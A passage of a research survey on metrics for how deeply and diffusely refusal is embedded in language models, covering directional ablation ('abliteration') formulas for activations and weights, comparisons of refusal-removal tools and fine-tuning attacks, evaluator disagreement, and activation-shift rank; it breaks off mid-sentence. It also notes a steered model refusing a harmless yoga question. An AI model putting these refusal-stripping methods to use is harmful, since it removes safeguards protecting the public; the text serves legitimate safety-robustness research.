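# Metrics for how deeply and diffusely safety behavior is embedded in a neural network

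## What can it mean for safety behavior to be deep or diffuse?

A language model's safety behavior is how it responds to requests that its developer does not want it to fulfill, such as requests for weapon instructions or code that steals passwords. The form researchers study most is refusal, in which the model declines the request. Developers add refusal late in training, and other people can often remove it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports that further training on ten to a hundred harmful examples can be enough. Results like this have led researchers to ask how firmly the behavior is built in, and to describe it as shallow or deep, localized or distributed. But each of these words covers several properties, and a network can have one without the others.

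### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. A 300-token answer takes 300 of these steps, and each step depends on the tokens picked in earlier ones.

The models in this literature are almost all transformers, which are stacks of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). At each token position the network keeps a running vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

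$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block has added its part. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself. If one follows the formula down the stack, the vector at any layer turns out to be the starting vector for that token plus everything the layers so far have added. The vector at the top fixes the probabilities of the next token. Because the stream is a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step between layers), an experimenter can subtract one layer's contribution, or the part that lies along one direction, and watch what happens to the answer.

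A model's weights are the numbers inside its attention and MLP blocks. Training sets them, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the vectors that the weights produce from a particular prompt. An edit to activations lasts for one run, while an edit to weights is saved in the model file and included in every copy of it.

A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it will continue more or less anything. An aligned model is the same network after instruction and safety training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people preferred, or direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment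 Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The base model answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, and the aligned model never did. 96.1% of the aligned model's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### Five properties under two words

Depth can mean position in the stack of layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights and checked whether refusal transferred with them. In both model families tested, the refusal that transferred was mostly in MLP blocks, and layers 8 to 11 stood out repeatedly. But how deeply a behavior is embedded depends on how many layers take part, so a behavior confined to layer 30 of 32 is deep in the stack without being deeply embedded.

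Qi and colleagues use "shallow" and "deep" differently, to describe how far into an answer safety training has an effect. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's output mainly over the first few tokens, and deep if the model can still recover after a harmful opening.

Diffuseness usually means the number of neurons, weights or directions in activation space that carry the behavior. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) presents a training method meant to spread refusal across many neurons. The method switches off the neurons that dominate refusal, makes the rest of the network relearn the behavior, and drops further neurons at random to keep refusal from concentrating in a new small group. A low count can be an underestimate. Experimenters can often steer refusal with a single direction, but as Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that the direction is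 the only one that works, or that it captures everything the network represents about refusing.

The count also depends on which behavior is measured. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a model in which about 50 neurons control the stock refusal phrasing. With 50 to 200 neurons disabled, the model stopped using this phrasing but still warned about harm, and the warnings persisted with 500 disabled. Disabling the 50 also changed the replies to 7 of 17 prompts about suicide from unclear to refusals. The refusal phrasing was therefore concentrated in a few neurons, while the tendency to warn was spread out across the same network. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly caution that accounts in which safety training changes the output but leaves the underlying representations partly unchanged are hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

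Another property is how much safety behavior depends on the same parts of the network as ordinary ability. If the two overlap heavily, an attacker who removes refusal also damages the model's abilities. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clean case of separation. Its models run one block of layers several times, and whoever serves the model can choose the number of passes. At half the usual number, one model kept 89% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems (0.692 against 0.775), while the rate at which it gave real help with harmful requests rose from 0.038 to 0.205. By contrast, when two of the 28 layers were removed from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept only 62.5% of its mathematical ability but 89.4% of its tendency to refuse harmful requests more often than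 harmless ones. Whether safety or ability degrades first seems to depend on the architecture and on what is removed.

The last property is how much it takes to remove the safety behavior, measured in the examples, training steps or changed weights an attacker needs. This is what people mostly care about when they ask whether safety is deep, and the other four properties might explain it. For example, *Localizing Safety Alignment* proposes that refusal is brittle because it depends so heavily on a small share of the parameters. That is plausible, but testing it requires measuring both properties separately.

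Safety behavior can have some of these properties without the others, as in a hypothetical model with 40 layers. When the model receives a harmful request, each layer adds 1 unit to the residual stream along one particular direction, at the position from which the model picks the first token of its answer. If the total exceeds 20, the model opens with "I cannot" and then continues to decline. The layers make no such additions at later positions, and the direction plays no role in grammar or arithmetic.

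| What the experimenter does | Units left out of 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one layer's contribution | 39 | Refuses |
| Removes the direction everywhere | 0 | Complies |
| Writes the first few tokens of the answer | 40, at a position already passed | Complies |
| Retrains the last layer to add −25 instead of 1 | 14 | Complies |

This model's safety is about as diffuse as it could be across layers, since an experimenter must silence 20 of the 40 before refusal fails, but it is as concentrated as possible across directions. It also extends only one token into the answer, shares nothing with ordinary ability, and fails when a single layer is retrained. An experimenter could therefore correctly report distributed safety after testing only layers, or localized safety after testing only directions.

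### Scoring refusal and scoring harm

All of these measurements rely on counting answers, which can be scored in two ways. A refusal score records whether the model declined, and a harm score records whether the answer contains something dangerous. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. It should be computed from the harm score, but many papers have counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

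Early researchers tested jailbreaks by searching answers for stock refusal phrases and counting any answer without one as a successful attack (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). This method is easy to run and reproducible, but it counts useless answers as harmful. Later work used moderation classifiers, then language models as judges, then judges with a structured procedure. One of these, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Mu compared six evaluators with human labels on 400 answers, and JADES agreed with the labels most often, at 92.3%. The same team built JADES and that set of answers, but JADES also came first on a second set from a different group.

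A model's refusal rate can't be reliably calculated by subtracting its rate of unsafe answers from one. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and its first 400 characters matched a list of phrases such as "I can't" or "I apologize". A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, rated the same answers as safe or unsafe. The two labels disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests, or more than one in ten. In 8,917 of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. For example, one model was asked for a program to steal a company's data, and it repeated the request and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical". That answer doesn't help an attacker, but it doesn't count as a refusal under the phrase list. The other 736 answers matched a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe, which can happen when a model apologizes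 and then helps, or when the classifier errs.

Classifiers do err in that way. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluators on the same outputs from two Llama models under an attack that appends an optimized string to the request. One evaluator, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Measured attack success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and model. One evaluator rated Llama-2 the weaker model and another rated Llama-3 weaker, though the human labels showed hardly any difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The team also compared this attack with a much stronger one that deletes the refusal direction from the model, and all eight evaluators put the stronger attack ahead, by 58 to 91 percentage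 points. The choice of evaluator doesn't change the ranking when the gap is that large, but it may well do so when two models differ by only three points.

Measuring refusals only on harmful requests is not enough, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Azizi and colleagues therefore use the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a refusal gap of 0.8. The gap is 0 both for a model that always refuses and for one that never does. After standard safety training, one of their models, run at a quarter of its usual depth, gave harmful help on under 1% of requests, but it also refused 86.5% of harmless requests, and its refusal gap was only 0.118.

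### Four tests for a metric

Nobody observes depth directly, so a metric of depth is a proxy. Four tests help show whether the metric measures depth or something incidental: comparison with a control, stability, agreement with other measures, and preserved general ability.

Suppose that disabling 100 chosen neurons cuts refusal by 30 points. This result is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of disabling 100 random neurons, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against random components of matched size. Matching size may not be enough. Lee and colleagues found that refusal came back when they undid the two largest components of a harmful weight change, but not when they undid two random components. They add that the random components accounted for less of the change, so the comparison cannot show that the two largest components in particular matter.

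Controls can also reduce a measured effect without eliminating it. Azizi and colleagues pushed one model's activations along the refusal direction, which moved its refusal gap from −0.170 to +0.220. A push of equal length in a random direction moved the gap from −0.170 to −0.050. A random push therefore produced about 0.12 of the total shift of 0.39.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a formal test. One applies the same method to $B$ networks in which there is nothing to find, for instance because their weights are random, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one:

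$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 19 such networks and no result as large as the observed one, $\hat{p}$ is 1/20, or 0.05.

A finding is stable if it holds when details that shouldn't matter change, such as the random seed, the wording of the prompts, a setting of the method, or the set of test questions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and scored its safety on several benchmarks. After training, the model's rate of harmful answers was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. If they had used only one of these two benchmarks, their conclusion about whether the training made the model safer or less safe would have depended on which one they chose.

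Agreement between measures is the strongest evidence when the measures can fail in different ways. Two attack success rates scored by the same judge share that judge's mistakes. Azizi and colleagues measured refusal by letting the model answer freely, by forcing it to stop reasoning and answer, and by cutting all answers to equal length. They also compared the probability of a complying sentence with that of a refusing one, which requires no generated text or judge. The first three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other except at the lowest setting, where they differed by up to 0.156. The probability comparison confirmed the loss of refusal in two of the models but showed no effect in the largest model with reported results for it, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so the evidence for that model depends on generated answers.

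Preserved general ability matters because a broken model can be scored as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions until some of them answered everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of those letters unsafe. In Qwen-4B, the harm score rose with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model and is a rough sign of incoherence. Azizi and colleagues guard against this problem by discarding garbled answers before scoring, stating how many answers they kept, and reporting mathematics accuracy beside every safety figure. Without such a check, a metric that disables part of a network and counts missing refusals cannot distinguish a model that has lost its safety training from one that can no longer write coherently.

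## What does removing one activation direction measure?

Directional ablation deletes one direction from a model's activations. Experimenters then measure how often the model still refuses or how often the attack succeeds. The method needs no further training or examples of harmful answers, and its success on many models has become a standard argument that refusal is brittle. The measured rate depends on the model, but also on which direction the experimenters delete, where and how strongly they delete it, and what the judge counts as a refusal.

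### Computing a direction and deleting it

The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, usually just before the answer starts. Averaging over each set gives two vectors, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. The refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

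Suppose the stream held three numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (4, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the averages mostly cancels features that vary in the same way within both sets, such as the length of the request, but it keeps any feature that differs between the sets, even one unrelated to refusing.

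The dot product $r \cdot h$ gives the extent of an activation $h$ along $r$. Ablation subtracts that much of $r$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r.$$

For h = (2, 1, 2), the dot product with r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of h' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along the refusal direction. The third number hasn't changed because the third component of r is 0.

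Experimenters usually remove the direction at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which applies the method to a behavior other than refusal, points out that if they removed it at only one layer, later layers could write it back.

An experimenter can also make the deletion permanent. A matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream turns its input $x$ into $Wx$. Replacing it with

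$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

makes $r \cdot (W'x) = 0$ for every $x$. If the experimenter edits every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies each token's starting vector, the outcome is the same as deleting the direction during the run.

That equivalence fails in some recent models, including Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, which multiply each block's output by a learned list of gains before adding it to the stream. Gains of (1, 2, 1) would turn the ablated vector (0.8, −0.6, 2) into (0.8, −1.2, 2), whose dot product with r is −0.48, so the output would again have a component along r. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, corrected one abliteration method for this effect in four such models, and refusal fell by a further 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points. The largest drop was on Gemma-4-31B, where the corrected edit also lowered average benchmark performance by 21.4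 points.

### The original evidence

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested it on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the user's instruction. They used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose one candidate per model, looking for a vector that stopped refusal when deleted, caused refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model little.

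To test whether refusal depends on the direction, they deleted it at all layers and positions and gave the models 100 harmful requests. Models that had refused nearly all of these requests now gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added the unscaled difference vector at one layer while the models processed harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

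The edited models kept most of their general ability. Their scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics mostly stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original scores, except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

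Even in this first study, the same edit could give very different attack success rates with and without the model's default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). After the edit, Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with the prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof for such a direction, and they say it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

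### Several directions with a shared part

Other directions might work too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat it as a person, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 if parallel, 0 if perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

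Adding almost any of the directions at high strength made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. For example, one direction produced moral objections and another produced reminders that the model isn't human.

The directions had different effects when deleted. On a shared pool of prompts that unedited Gemma refused, deleting the direction for any single kind of refusal stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals, while deleting a direction computed from a mix of all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. Deleting the mixed direction stopped 69.5% in Llama-3-8B and 87.1% in Qwen-7B. The mixed direction is still one vector, so the gain came from choosing a better direction, not from deleting more of them. The effect also depended on the test prompts. Deleting the safety direction made refusal collapse on safety-style prompts but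 left a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the non-safety kinds.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what different kinds of refusal have in common. These networks represent an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features that recurred across the kinds of refusal and a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles.

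Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization. They began with a random vector and adjusted it until deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it left answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone here is every combination

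$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ (leaving out the zero vector), and every direction in it should control refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although the weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension rose.

A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The hypothetical 40-layer model refuses only if its total along one direction, u, exceeds 20 out of 40. Deleting any direction within 45 degrees of u cuts the total to 20 or less, so the model complies. Two directions at 45 degrees on opposite sides of u are perpendicular to each other, and together with the directions between them they form a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends only on u.

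Wollschläger and colleagues have a stricter test that rules out this explanation. They call two directions representationally independent if deleting either one does not change how strongly the other is present at any layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test. When they deleted a direction perpendicular to the difference of means, the difference-of-means component still shrank in later layers, because the network's computation links the two. But they also found several directions that were independent of the difference of means and of each other, and that broke refusal significantly more often than random vectors did. This could not happen in the hypothetical model, where an edit that does not change the total along u does not affect refusal.

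In Gemma 2 2B, attack success also rose with each additional independent direction the team deleted. With four or more deleted, it exceeded the rate from deleting the difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal in these models depends on more than one direction. The evidence would be stronger if the team had not optimized all the directions toward the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-of-means direction.

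A test that deletes one direction can understate what an attacker could achieve by deleting several. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), deleting the difference-of-means direction from Qwen2.5-7B gave an attack success rate of 0.65, while deleting five directions found by the paper's own method gave 0.96.

### What counts as absence, and which prompts to compare

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, but zero has no special meaning for the network. In the worked example, the average harmless activation (1, 1, 1) has a component of 1.4 along r. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, therefore treat refusal as a linear function plus a constant, and measure it from the harmless average:

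$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r + (r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}})\,r.$$

This turns (2, 1, 2) into (1.64, 0.52, 2), whose component along r is 1.4, the same as for a typical harmless request. The choice between plain ablation and the corrected formula can determine whether the experiment works. On a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, plain ablation produced strings of digits and fragments, while the corrected formula produced a fluent answer to a request for a botnet. A search for refusal phrases would have counted both outputs as successful attacks.

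The direction also depends on which harmless prompts are used. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), Young tried to isolate refusal by matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic, and reports that this yielded no working direction. The bar for a working direction was low, as the edited model had to answer only one of ten harmful prompts without refusing, with the edit made at just one layer and one of five strengths.

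Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, got the opposite result. They work at a security company and wanted a model that would help with authorized hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They computed directions by contrasting requests to carry out an attack with educational or defensive questions about the same technique. Removing these directions from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, cut its refusal of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%. The model still refused all requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation and 75% of those about violence, but only 44% of those about privacy violations. On a second set of prompts, refusal of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The team notes that the edited model complied most readily with prompts like those used to compute the directions. When they had computed directions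 from generic cybersecurity prompts, the edits also removed refusal of other harmful requests.

So topic matching can apparently either destroy the signal or narrow it, though the two studies used different models and prompts. An overall refusal rate would hide the narrowing. In the same project, the team applied one protocol to 24 models, again with cybersecurity prompts. On average, refusal rates fell by 22.3 points for misinformation requests, 15.5 for cybercrime and only 8.2 for copyright violations.

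### Does a resistant model resist, or did the tool fail?

Models respond differently to the same procedure. In that 24-model comparison, refusal fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B, 1.4 in Qwen3-14B and not at all in Mistral-Large. Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the type of safety training the best predictor of the drop. They report drops of about 30 points for models trained with direct preference optimization and 5 to 8 for those trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. But Qwen3-8B is in the GRPO group, so the type of training leaves much of the variation unexplained. They also say that other tools remove refusal from models that resisted theirs, including Mistral-Large.

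Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four public tools. One of them, Heretic, searches automatically for good settings. After Heretic was applied to eight models, the share of harmful prompts they answered without a refusal phrase ranged from 46% to 98%. Heretic also lowered the accuracy of Yi-1.5-9B on school mathematics from 70.9% to 52.1%, whereas accuracy was 72.4% after another tool, DECCP. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the network. The DECCP result makes that doubtful, unless DECCP removed much less refusal, because damage that depends on the tool may come from the edit itself.

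Young's 2026 study held more things constant, giving each method 100 search trials per model and the same limit on how far it could shift the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. A judge model, WildGuard, then scored answers to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that the newer model in each of the four main pairs of releases still refused. MPOA deletes one direction after removing its overlap with the harmless average, and preserves the scale of the weights. SOM deletes four directions that it finds by clustering harmful activations. ARA uses no direction and instead fits a separate change to each edited matrix so that outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones.

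| Model | Unedited | Difference of means | MPOA | SOM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Gemma-4-31B is the most robust of the four models by difference of means but the least robust by ARA. Olmo-3.1-32B is the most robust by MPOA. Ranking the models by depth of safety with only one of these methods would mostly measure how well that method works on each model.

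The individual figures are also noisy. When Young repeated the search with a different random seed on two smaller Qwen models, remaining refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The search was not exhaustive either. A publicly released edit of Qwen3.8-27B left 1.4% refusal with little loss of ability, while the best edit in the table left 14.0%. Remaining refusal is therefore an upper bound on what a better attack would leave.

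### Settings and scoring

Many tools add a strength setting α and compute $h - \alpha(r \cdot h)\,r$. Setting α = 1 gives ablation. At α = 2 the component along r keeps its size but changes sign, and in the worked example α = 8 would take it from 2 to −14. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a sweep of α on Qwen3-8B, using a direction for topics that are politically sensitive in China. Most refusals remained at α = 2 and none at α = 8, and the text began to lose coherence at α = 20. If the paper used the usual formula, the result at α = 8 shows that a hard push away from the direction stops refusal, but not that refusal needs the direction, because ablation is a change half as large as the one at α = 2, where most refusals survived.

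The choice of layers can matter just as much. Hadetskyi and colleagues edited up to 30% of each model's layers. In the most susceptible models, spreading the edited layers evenly through most of the network removed up to about 70 points more refusal than choosing the layers with the strongest refusal signal. Marshall and colleagues, who intervened at one layer, found that choosing a poor layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

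Some studies try many edits and count a prompt as broken if any of them works, which inflates the score. If each of 96 edits had an independent 0.05 probability of succeeding on a given prompt, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or 99.3%. Real edits are not independent, so the inflation is smaller, but the score still needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Wollschläger and colleagues compared attacks using several directions from a cone with equally many random samples of the answer under a single direction. The cone was better for small numbers of attempts, but with many attempts, the randomness of sampling accounted for most of the success.

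Deleting random directions is another control. In the RFM-AGOP experiments, this had no effect on the refusal rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, even when ten directions were deleted at once. In Qwen3-1.7B it raised attack success from 0.22 to 0.45, so much of ablation's effect on that small model may have little to do with refusal. A null result is more convincing if the random edit visibly changed the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting a random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 answers, but the behavior under study appeared in 19 answers, compared with 21 without the edit.

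Judges can err in either direction. Young's 2025 comparison found an attack success rate of 72.2% when searching for refusal phrases and 95.7% when using a trained classifier on the same answers. Many edited models still gave disclaimers but answered the request.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found the opposite error in Gemma-2-9B. They removed 250 sparse-autoencoder features linked to refusing questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 35% when measured by a phrase-based classifier. When measured by a language model judge that could also label an answer as a deflection, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of answers after the removal were neither, so the model had mostly changed how it declined. The study used only 20 prompts and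 removed many features instead of one direction, but any ablation scored by stock phrases could mislead in the same way.

### Why one direction need not mean one place

Deleting a single direction r is a narrow edit only in activation space. In a 32-layer model, Arditi and colleagues' procedure intervenes after every attention block and every MLP block, which makes 64 places for each token, and it blocks whatever any of those components writes along r. An ablation can therefore pass all these checks (deleting r ends refusal, the answers are coherent and harmful, and deleting random directions has no effect) without showing that the model stores its safety in that direction.

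A computation can be spread across many layers and weights and still pass its result through a narrow readout, as in the hypothetical 40-layer model. Qwen 1.8B shows signs of this. When Arditi and colleagues looked for the attention heads that wrote most strongly along its refusal direction, they studied the top eight rather than a single dominant one. Successful ablation shows that later computation depends on the direction. An experimenter has to intervene on layers and weights separately to find out where the model recognizes a harmful request or how many weights take part.

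We can conclude even less from a failed ablation. Difference of means didn't change how often Gemma-4-31B refused, but ARA cut its refusal rate to 0.6%, so the first result was clearly not evidence of robust refusal. The comparison prompts may have produced a poor direction, the gains may have reintroduced part of it, or later layers may have compensated. Refusal in this model may also occupy many directions. We can't tell from ARA's success whether it does, because ARA differs from the other methods in its objective and search space as well as in how many dimensions it can change.

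## Can activation geometry reveal fragility before any attack?

Directional ablation tests refusal by trying to break it. Some researchers want to detect fragility earlier, from a model's activations before anyone attacks it. Safety training shifts these activations, and if it shifts them along only a few directions, a small change might be enough to move them back. This argument needs a sound measurement of how concentrated the shift is, and evidence that models with more concentrated shifts break more easily.

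### Counting the directions that training changed

An experimenter gives the same prompt to a base model and to its aligned version, records each residual stream at one layer and at the last token of the prompt, and subtracts. The resulting vector shows how training moved the activation for that prompt. The vectors for $n$ prompts, side by side, form a matrix:

$$M = \big[\,h_{\text{aligned}}(x_1) - h_{\text{base}}(x_1),\ \dots,\ h_{\text{aligned}}(x_n) - h_{\text{base}}(x_n)\,\big].$$

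A standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for most of this matrix, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remainder, and so on. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much it accounts for. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total, here 95%:

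$$\operatorname{rank}_{0.05}(M) = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \ge 0.95\sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big\}.$$

If the squared values are 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first two directions reach 94% and the first three reach 97%, so the effective rank is 3.

A large shift common to all prompts can hide smaller changes from the effective rank. Suppose training moved every activation the same way, with a squared value of 980, and also made smaller changes along 20 other directions, with a squared value of 1 each. The common shift accounts for 98% of the total, so the effective rank is 1. If the experimenter subtracts the average column first, the common shift disappears and the effective rank is 19.

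Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of this kind in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map plus a constant from the activations before this training to those after it. The constant absorbs any shift common to all activations, so the effective rank describes only the change made by the rest of the map. After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. After direct preference optimization, it kept rising to the last layer. In the later layers, the largest direction of change was a good predictor of whether the model would refuse, while smaller directions responded to features of the jailbreaks, such as role-play and fictional framing.

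### The chat template inflates the count

Pan and colleagues compared two versions of a chat model. Comparing a base model with an aligned model introduces another problem. The aligned model normally receives each request inside a chat template, a set of markers showing whose turn it is, while the base model normally receives plain text. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore measures the effect of the markers as well as the effect of training.

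*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) separated the two effects by running base and aligned models with and without the template. The experiment covered three pairs of models, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Nakamura reports effective rank as a share of the residual stream's width. The table converts the shares for the harmful prompts to approximate numbers of directions, averaged over layers.

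| Matrix | What it subtracts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Base without template from aligned with template | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-controlled | Base with template from aligned with template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within-aligned | Aligned without template from aligned with template | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | Average template-controlled shift on harmless prompts from each template-controlled shift on harmful ones | 41 | 43 | 59 |

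Using the template on both sides lowers the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Formatting had accounted for most of the directions in the naive count for Llama, and about half for Gemma and Qwen.

The corrected figures of 12 to 17 are low mainly because of a large common shift, as in the example with 20 small directions, so they don't count the directions that carry safety. When Nakamura subtracted the average column, the effective rank rose to 76–80 in all three models. Much of the common shift also appears on harmless prompts, so it probably reflects a general effect of post-training on chat models. With an 80% threshold instead of 95%, the template-controlled rank fell to 1 in Llama and Gemma and to about 1.2 in Qwen. The figures are also averages over layers, and the rank varies widely between layers. In Qwen, it was 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer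 24.

The number of prompts matters less, at least for the template-controlled matrix. At a middle layer, Llama's rank was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, while Gemma's was 12, 22 and 24, so the estimates had nearly levelled off.

Contrasts unrelated to safety also have low rank. Nakamura compared English with French and questions with statements in Llama and Gemma, and found effective ranks of roughly 31 to 37 directions, only 1.9 to 2.7 times the safety figure. Networks seem to represent many concepts in a small part of activation space, and refusal may be just one of them.

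### Recovering the refusal direction

To find the direction in which safety training changes activations, researchers need to subtract the average shift on harmless prompts. Nakamura compared the top direction of each matrix with the aligned model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity was 0.18 to 0.37 for the naive matrix and 0.18 to 0.39 with template control, because the common shift still dominated. Subtracting the harmless-prompt average raised the similarity to 0.86 in Gemma, 0.77 in Llama and 0.50 in Qwen.

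Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix equals

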